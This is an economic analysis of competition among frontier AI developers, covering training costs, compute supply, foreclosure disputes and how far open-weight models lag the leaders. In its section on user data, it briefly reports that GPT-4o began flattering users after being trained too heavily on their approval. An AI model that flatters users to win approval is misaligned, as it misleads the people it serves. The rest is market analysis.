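Developers seem to choose how much they spend on training frontier models. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Developers could have used those savings to cut their spending, but they spent more. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They also report that spending on computing for frontier models grew 3.09-fold a year over about fifteen years. By 2025, commentators were guessing that GPT-5 cost $1 billion.

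Developers keep spending because they compete on quality. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models this competition as a "Red Queen Effect", in which an AI model's value depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. When one developer improves its model, the others' models lose value, so all developers have to keep investing just to hold their position. Korinek and Vipra observe that scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with computing power, make the spending easier to justify because a developer knows roughly what improvement it is buying.

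The number of leading developers also fits Sutton's theory. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate, 36 times as much. If the fixed cost had stayed constant, the market would have room for six times as many developers. Instead, the leading group grew from one developer in September 2023 to four in November 2024, then stood at about three in late 2026. After the early period when other developers caught up, the group did not grow further, even though spending did. But three years is a short record, and a shortage of chips could have produced the same result.

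Korinek and Vipra calculate that simply extrapolating the trend in costs gives models that cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If staying at the frontier cost $1 trillion a year, two developers would need a market of $4 trillion and three would need $9 trillion. The world economy is about $110 trillion. They do not expect the trend to continue indefinitely, because no sector can keep growing faster than the whole economy, but they add that AI might speed up economic growth itself.

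### Fixed cost relative to demand

Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that fixed costs are small relative to demand. They base this on a market in which $1 billion of upfront investment and $5 billion of running costs bring in over $10 billion of revenue. Comparing fixed costs with demand is right in principle, since the formula also depends only on the ratio of S to F.

Their numbers are shakier, because the $5 billion comes from a 2024 report about OpenAI's costs while the revenue is for 2025. Even if the figures are correct, they are stronger evidence against a monopoly than against an oligopoly. If the whole market were twice OpenAI's expected $13 billion and each developer had to spend $1 billion, the formula would give five developers, few enough for the market to count as highly concentrated.

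The accounts for 2026 show much higher fixed costs, although they don't list training separately. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and lost $567 million, so it spent roughly $17.6 billion. At PitchBook's estimate of its gross margin for the previous quarter, about 44%, running the models for customers would have cost about $9.5 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for research, training, sales and administration, or $32 billion a year. The $8 billion is 47% of the quarter's revenue, compared with less than 10% in Goldstein and Salib's example.

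OpenAI's figure is probably higher. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the quarter. If its revenue covered the cost of answering requests, it spent at least that much on everything else, a rate of about $44 billion a year.

With F at $32 billion and the two companies' sales as the whole market, the formula leaves room for only one developer. If Google sold as much as Anthropic, S would be $176 billion and there would be room for two. These estimates are too low, because some of the $32 billion pays for sales staff and because research done this year earns money next year. Halving F, or doubling S to allow for next year's growth, gives two or three developers.

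The market cannot support six developers under any of these calculations. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion that fixed costs are small relative to demand does not hold at 2026 budgets.

Their remaining argument is that demand may grow faster than cost. Demand did grow faster recently, if the old cost trend still held. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose more than sixfold, from about $16 billion in August 2025 to about $105 billion a year later, while computing costs historically grew about threefold a year. At those rates, the number of developers the market could hold would rise by nearly half each year. But the cost data cover only each model's final training run and end in 2023. Sutton's theory also gives a reason to expect budgets to catch up, because investors will fund larger ones once the revenue appears.

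### One model for many uses

Korinek and Vipra identify economies of scope as well as scale. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products for less than separate firms could. A foundation model, trained once for general use, can plan a holiday, check code and give health advice. Adapting it to each use costs extra, but far less than the original training.

Suppose general training costs $10 billion and each adaptation costs $100 million. A developer that serves twenty uses spends $12 billion, or $600 million per use. A company that trained its own frontier model only to give health advice would spend $10.1 billion. It will almost certainly rent a general model instead. It can still improve that model with its own data, as Korinek and Vipra note hospitals can do with treatment records. Economies of scope make the market larger, which leaves room for more general developers,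 but the same few developers then supply the model in every field.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Narechania wrote with Ganesh Sitaraman, describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic. A summary of a later interview, *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, refers to a "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly". Natural oligopoly fits the 2026 figures better, which weakens the case for treating AI like a local water company that is its area's only supplier.

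### From several developers to one

Korinek and Vipra also worry about tipping, in which a competitive market shifts towards one dominant firm and stays there. They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. The hope of monopoly profits attracted many firms, which competed fiercely for years while losing money. When the losses became unsustainable, most of them left, and the survivors began to earn those profits. On this view, AI developers accept heavy losses now because they hope to become dominant later.

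Some smaller developers have already given up on independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of new models played an important part in all three deals.

They name four forces that tipped the platform markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from data, and user inertia. AI has large economies of scale and scope. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each person as others join, are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour signs up. Inertia is probably modest for businesses that can send requests to several models. It may be stronger among people who pay a flat monthly fee for one chatbot, since a second subscription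 costs the same however little they use it.

Vertical integration, where one company controls successive stages of supply, could further reduce the number of developers. A company that makes both AI models and something needed to develop them, such as chips or data, can refuse to supply rivals. A company that owns popular office software can build its own model into it, as Google and Microsoft have done. If the customers behind half of a $100 billion market bought AI only as part of such packages, independent developers would be competing for the other $50 billion. At a fixed cost of $4 billion each, there would be room for three instead of five.

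Integration can also lower prices, because two separate firms each add a markup while a combined firm adds only one. Korinek and Vipra describe both the benefits and the harms, and leave competition authorities to weigh them. Goldstein and Salib leave integration out of their analysis because they find its effect on market power hard to predict. Their argument against natural monopoly therefore applies only to models sold on their own, and much of Google's AI is not sold that way.

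### Data from users

Narechania also argues that the first developer in a market collects recent, relevant data from its customers before any competitor can. If that data improves the product, and the better product brings in more customers and more data, the developer's lead would persist even if training became cheap.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* works out when such a loop produces a single winner. Data goes out of date, so a developer's stock of it shrinks unless users keep adding to it. If developers learn from new data faster than the old data loses value, a small lead grows until one firm dominates; otherwise, the leader's advantage fades and the developers stay roughly equal. The paper's simulation also shows one firm coming to dominate when learning is fast enough, but it contains only the mechanisms already in the theory. It therefore confirms that the argument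 is consistent but gives no evidence of which outcome to expect in the industry.

Diminishing returns work against the loop. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that lagging firms can benefit more from extra data than leaders do if its value falls quickly enough. A developer with a million conversations learns more from the next thousand than one with a billion does. Goldstein and Salib suspect that user data eventually does harm. They cite GPT-4o, which began to flatter people in 2025 after OpenAI trained it too heavily on users' approval.

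Their other point is that training has shifted to reinforcement learning in practice environments, to which ordinary users contribute almost nothing. Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, before this shift was complete, that user data was not the main source of improvement. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also says the authorities' fears about data are overstated and warns that intervening early could harm competition.

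The change weakens the argument for tipping, though perhaps only temporarily. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by directing people over video. Coding tools may already be an exception, because programmers who accept or reject a model's changes are in effect grading its answers.

The practice environments used in reinforcement learning cost money to build, and a developer needs them no matter how few customers it has. A newcomer no longer has to attract millions of users before it can train a competitive model, but it has to pay for more engineering. Reinforcement learning has thus shifted part of the leaders' advantage from data that a newcomer could not buy to fixed costs that it can pay if it finds investors.

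Data from the open web has become harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79% of American news sites blocked the program OpenAI used to collect text. Developers that had copied those pages earlier kept their copies, but a newcomer must negotiate for access or do without. Unlike most training costs, this disadvantage is a barrier to entry even on Stigler's strict definition.

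## Who controls the computing power

A newcomer that has raised money for a frontier model still has to find chips, memory, a building, electricity and usually lenders. It can rent computing power from a cloud company instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but then it depends on how well the cloud company has competed with other buyers for the same supplies.

### Chips and memory

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 it took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Because it has more orders than chips, Nvidia has to choose which customers to supply first.

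Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out the most computing capacity, pay lower prices than Nvidia's average customer. It cites Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Companies that order early also benefit, because Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour the prices it had already agreed. It plans new prices for its next financial year, which starts in early 2027, so a newcomer that orders then will probably pay more than a company that ordered in 2026.

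How many chips a buyer can get may also depend on what else it buys. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the US Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment. The inquiry may not lead to any finding against Nvidia.

The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. About $203 billion of the total falls in its next financial year and $92 billion in the year after. A developer that buys finished Nvidia systems benefits from these contracts. But a company that designs its own chip to avoid Nvidia needs memory from the same three suppliers,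 and Nvidia has already reserved years of their output. Nvidia may have signed the contracts only to avoid running short, but they still make it harder for rival chipmakers to get memory.

### A building and a grid connection

Large data centres take years to build. Meta has committed to lease new ones in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Even the biggest customers can't count on getting capacity on time. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered.

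The largest AI data centres now draw about as much power as a power station produces. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Oracle plans to add 7,000 megawatts across its sites and to pass 10,000 by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

The longest waits can be for electricity. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, explains that a country may have enough power overall while one region lacks the lines to deliver it. Parts of West London ran short partly because data centres had clustered there, and from 2022 some housing developers were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. The grid there served applicants in the order they applied. Under that system, latecomers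 go to the back of the queue, however rich or useful they are.

### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres but exempted sites with their own power. A rule like this can favour established companies even if its wording is neutral. A pause on new approvals does not affect data centres that are already connected, so a company with many of them can keep working while it waits for the next one, while a newcomer waiting for its first site has no data centre to use in the meantime.

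A developer can get around the pause by building a power plant, but this is harder for small firms to afford. If a plant for one site cost $200 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of a year's capital spending at a company that invests $200 billion annually, but a fifth of all the money held by a start-up that had raised $1 billion.

This kind of rule can be a barrier to entry even under Stigler's strict definition, because the established company connected its older sites without having to build a plant for them. For any new site, though, the company faces the same choice as the newcomer.

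The exemption can also help an entrant. In 2024 xAI, then barely a year old, started its first data centre in Memphis, powered partly by gas turbines it brought in itself. A developer with enough money but no place in the queue is better off with such an exemption than under a strict first-come, first-served rule.

Ireland has made a similar requirement permanent. Data centres there went from 5% of national electricity demand in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Marciniak reports that new ones must now provide enough generation or storage to match the most power they are allowed to draw, and must also develop additional renewable supply. The regulator was protecting the grid, but unlike a pause, which delays a newcomer, a permanent requirement adds to its costs for as long as it builds.

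### Who can pay

The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with some Financial Times figures that were relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
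|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Oracle comes next, with $90–95 billion planned for its financial year to May 2027. In their latest quarter, these five companies together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations covered its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

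Even hyperscalers now need outside money, but few others can raise as much. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with the support of three chipmakers. By the end of September, Alphabet had also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than eight times the combined annual sales of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rate.

A developer that loses money has to rely on another company's credit. Nvidia has given $105 billion of credit support to a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. This support lowers the risk to lenders if OpenAI can't pay. A start-up without a guarantor will pay more for the same building, or may not get one built at all. The main supplier of chips therefore has some influence over which developers can get finance.

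OpenAI's budget shows how much a rival would need to spend. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training. The same split in 2026 would put the cost of research and training compute at about $25 billion, before salaries.

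### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

Ownership and use are different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips, look like this:

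| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that OpenAI's lead over Google is uncertain, but the growth is clearer. OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold in two years. A newcomer with the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023, around 103,000 H100-equivalents, would have had a sixth of the smallest fleet in the table at the end of 2025.

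### Cloud companies that invest in developers

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Each investor also rents computing capacity to the developer it backed and develops its own models. Marciniak sees a conflict of interest when one company supplies, invests in and competes with the same customer.

US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies in these partnerships had received equity and rights to a share of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, exercise some control, or be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $5 billion and gets $4 billion of it back as rent, it has in effect paid mostly in computing capacity. This is attractive to a developer that can't get capacity elsewhere, and it costs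 the investor less than $5 billion.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it costly for the partner developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else sees. The staff studied only these partnerships, and they did not measure any harm or accuse anyone of breaking the law.

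OpenAI and Anthropic have become less dependent on any single supplier of computing power. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone but now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

The partnerships let two start-ups enter the market and challenge Google, but they may do less for the next one because much of the computing capacity is already under contract. Amazon's cloud business has $578 billion in outstanding orders, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' analysis. Oracle has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

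### When withholding an input pays

Foreclosure means using control over an input to deny it to competitors who need it. *Artificial Intelligence* takes the idea from the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole and treats it as the way a concentrated supplier gains power over the markets it sells to.

A chip shortage removes a cloud company's main commercial reason for supplying a rival AI developer, which is the profit it would lose by refusing. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year in profit by renting chips to a developer whose model competes with its own. If it refuses, some of the developer's customers switch to the cloud company's model, which brings in $0.4 billion. The company is $0.6 billion worse off, so it is better off renting to the developer. But if chips are so scarce that someone else would rent them at the same price, the company can refuse the developer, keep the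 $1 billion and still gain the $0.4 billion.

The owners of computing power keep supplying competitors in 2026, although on this reasoning foreclosure should be common. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents some of its data centres to both Anthropic and Google. Google has also been building up stock to sell complete systems based on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google may supply Anthropic because it owns part of the company and gains when Anthropic does well, an incentive that would not apply to a newcomer in which Google has no stake. SpaceX may rent out its data centres because it needs the money.

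### OpenAI and Cursor

A clearer refusal to supply came at the next stage, where the input is the finished model. Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the cut-off date, and that it would give Cursor no new models before then. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

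OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it can't be confident SpaceX will respect its terms. It cites Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, which those terms forbid. The grievance is real, but OpenAI's fear is that a rival will learn from its models, so the stated reason doesn't rule out foreclosure, which means cutting off a rival's access to something it needs to compete.

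OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models will probably have little effect. Foreclosure works only if the customer can't replace what it loses, and Cursor largely can. Its chief executive said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that users can still connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic, which had more to gain from Cursor's business, promised to increase the computing power behind Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

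According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and cut off OpenAI two months later for using Claude in internal tests. A software company bought by one AI developer risks losing access to the others' models. Losing access would matter far more if all the leading developers refused it at once.

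### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the website where most developers of open-weight models publish their models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

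Rival chipmakers would be the most exposed. Nvidia could make the site's software run best on its own hardware and let support for AMD's or Google's chips fall behind. It has a strong incentive to do so, because its gross margin of about 75% makes every customer it keeps from switching valuable. If rival chips became less useful, developers would have fewer ways to avoid the queue for Nvidia's chips.

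It is less able to do this because developers can publish their model weights elsewhere within hours. The site is valuable because millions of people are used to it and have built software around it, so clumsy favouritism would drive some of them away. A slow decline in support for other chips would be harder to notice.

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to all clouds and chips. Huang has since left the company, and a voluntary promise is easier to drop than a condition that a regulator attaches to a merger. Nvidia does not control the site until the deal closes, so the case shows how foreclosure could happen but does not yet show that it has.

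### How newcomers can still get capacity

Nvidia has real competitors. Google's own TPUs make up about three quarters of its compute, and Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of them in 2026. Amazon makes a chip called Trainium, and AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories. These chips weaken Nvidia more than they weaken the hyperscalers, since two of the main alternatives belong to Google and Amazon, which are hyperscalers themselves.

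The growth of specialist cloud companies is more encouraging for entrants. According to the German analysis, CoreWeave plans to invest $38 billion in 2026 and Nebius $27 billion. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses almost tripled in a year, while its sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%, so the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56%. If that continues, the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute may stop rising.

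But a chip in a specialist's data centre isn't necessarily available to a newcomer. Microsoft rents capacity from such companies and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta rents from CoreWeave. Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements that give it part of the specialists' rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

xAI is the best example of a newcomer that got what it needed. Musk founded it in 2023, and less than three years later it had the fifth-largest fleet in Epoch AI's table, most of it its own. It has since become a supplier to others, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. This proves that the queues are passable for a founder with exceptional access to capital. It is weak evidence about anyone else, and even xAI ended up inside a larger company.

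Governments have tried to widen access with public computing programmes. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory would have about two fifths of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and many users would have to share it. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource mostly gives researchers time on existing machines.

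These programmes can help universities a lot. Marciniak cites a study of 171,394 computer-science papers, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost ground, partly because they lacked computing power. But the programmes are too small to create another frontier developer.

### Shortages that will end and shortages that may last

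More factories could end the shortage of chips and memory. Kress has said Nvidia may pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion. Even now, most of the world's AI chips are used outside the leading laboratories, so a newcomer can in principle outbid a company that uses them to rank advertisements or recommend videos.

The supply of computing power outside the top laboratories may shrink. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole, and that once the top laboratories hold most of it, their growth will depend on how fast total production grows. A newcomer would then have to compete with frontier developers for chips.

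The shortage of grid connections will take longer to fix, because new transmission lines need land and permits. Funding may stay scarce even when chips are plentiful, because developers have so far spent their savings from cheaper computing on larger training runs, which a newcomer would have to match.

The leaders' long contracts guarantee them computing power during a shortage, but in a surplus they would still owe the old prices while newcomers paid less. American telecoms companies created a similar surplus when they laid too much fibre in the late 1990s, and that fibre later carried the internet economy's traffic. AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre, so a newcomer would have only a few years to use the cheap ones, though the buildings and grid connections would stay useful for longer.

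## Whether followers and open-weight models keep the market open

A market with few sellers can still have low prices if other firms could enter it quickly. Economists call such a market contestable. William Baumol and his colleagues worked out the theory around 1980. In a perfectly contestable market, even a lone seller charges no more than its costs, because a newcomer could enter, undercut it and leave again without losing its investment. The usual example is an air route with one airline. If that airline raises its fares, a rival can fly a plane on the route for a season and then use it elsewhere. A market is less contestable if newcomers have to spend a lot of money they can't recover, or if incumbents can cut their prices as soon as a newcomer arrives.

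Training a frontier model fits this theory badly, since a developer can't get its money back if the model fails. Selling access to an open-weight model fits much better. A hosting company downloads the weights, rents chips if it can find them, charges slightly more than its running costs, and stops when the business is no longer profitable. The leaders therefore face competition from fast followers, which match a frontier model months later at much lower cost, and from every company that hosts the models those followers publish. A leader can charge no more than the price of the best open-weight model plus what its own model's extra quality is worth to the customer.

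### Why following is cheap

Much of Goldstein and Salib's case against monopoly depends on fast following. They argue that it costs little to train a model as good as the best one from a few months earlier, so the developer that spent heavily to reach that level first can charge monopoly prices only briefly.

This is partly because performance rises slowly with compute. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the training compute and a is a small number that OpenAI researchers estimated at about 0.05 in 2020. At that value, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 12% higher, and halving the error takes about a million times more compute.

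The cost of reaching a given performance also keeps falling as developers find more efficient ways to train. On the estimate that Goldstein and Salib use, it halves every eight months. Matching a model that originally cost $1 billion therefore costs $1 billion × 2^(−t/8) after t months:

| Months after the original | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 6 | $595 million |
| 8 | $500 million |
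| 16 | $250 million |
| 24 | $125 million |
| 32 | $63 million |

With both effects combined, a follower that spends $100 million six months after the leader can buy about a sixth of the compute it would need to match the leader exactly, but its error is only about 9% higher than the leader's.

Falling costs alone don't explain how followers catch up so fast. Goldstein and Salib call it "cheap" to build an equally good model six months later, but six months of falling costs saves only 40%, and a tenfold saving takes about 27 months. To catch up sooner on a small budget, a follower has to accept a slightly worse model, copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs.

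Their main example is DeepSeek V3, which they say arrived a year after GPT-4 and cost a tenth as much to train. The two releases were about 21 months apart, and the reported costs differ about twentyfold, at just over $5 million for DeepSeek V3 and over $100 million for GPT-4. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had halved every eight months, it would have fallen to about $16 million by then. DeepSeek spent less than that and produced a better model than GPT-4.

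Goldstein and Salib respond to the objection that the $5 million leaves out research. They argue that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. This is a good answer for a company that wants to copy V3, but one that wants to stay close to the frontier as it advances has to keep doing research. Epoch AI reports that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

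Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a second company could have built a line a few years after the first and competed on price. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had plenty of money and computers and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

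They even welcome a little market power. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that firms innovate most when they can profit from a lead but can't hold it for long, which is roughly the position followers leave AI developers in.

This works only if the brief profits cover the cost of leading. If followers take three quarters of the spending that would otherwise go to frontier models, then by the square-root formula the market can support only half as many frontier developers. Followers' cheap models hold prices down, but they may also leave fewer firms at the frontier. Gahntz describes a similar scenario, "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil but only companies on Exxon's scale can afford to produce them.

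Goldstein and Salib wrote before the models of mid-2026 were released. Their sources run to March 2026, and they name GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 as the most capable systems. Their evidence on compute and falling costs also comes from studies of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, although they argue that reinforcement learning now matters more. Following the leading developers may cost more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

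### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from the three months it estimated in October 2025. Both estimates use its Capabilities Index, on which the average gap grew from about 7 points to 8. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score five months earlier, though the margins of error on all these scores are wide.

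Another index gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores from 17 June. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

These lags all measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. A leader setting prices cares about the forward-looking gap, which can be longer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. If open-weight models improve at the same rate, they need about seven months, rather than four, to make up 8 points.

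Tests that developers can see in advance may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people running private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to run open-weight models, and that these companies may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

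The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided that problem by running the weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. The results vary greatly between tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
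| Competition mathematics (public) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the unpublished test, CAISI found the model well below even the older Opus 4.6. Developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tests. Part of the pattern can be explained more simply, because all three models score near 100% in mathematics, so the mathematics test can no longer separate them, and rewriting programs may just be harder.

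Cybersecurity is one of the areas where a lag matters most, because defenders can use the time to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen.

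Later tests are less favourable to followers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and of six to seven months on cybersecurity for GLM-5.3 in October. Epoch AI and AISI use different cyber tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. The published results suggest a lag of roughly four to seven months, but it is probably longer on work that no developer could prepare for.

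### How much use open-weight models win

Open-weight models do best when usage is measured by the amount of text processed. Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights, had about two thirds of the usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, though that service reaches only one group of buyers. Many people also adapt open-weight models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, but notes that this is not a market share. The count includes adaptations whether or not anyone uses them.

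The followers have very little revenue compared with the leading developers. CAISI reports that Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025 and has doubled its revenue every year since 2022. If its revenue doubled again in 2026, Z.ai would take in about as much that year as Anthropic did in just over a day in the third quarter. Revenue understates the use of open-weight models, since a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines may pay Z.ai nothing. None of these figures measures the share of all AI work that open-weight models do.

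Followers can hold prices down without a large market share, because a customer that could switch to one can bargain for a discount and stay with its current developer. The effect depends on how many customers could switch, and for which work.

### What a few months' lead is worth

AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. A buyer with only such tasks would have little reason to pay Anthropic. Anthropic's sales suggest that many buyers have harder tasks or value something else, such as technical support or a supplier outside China.

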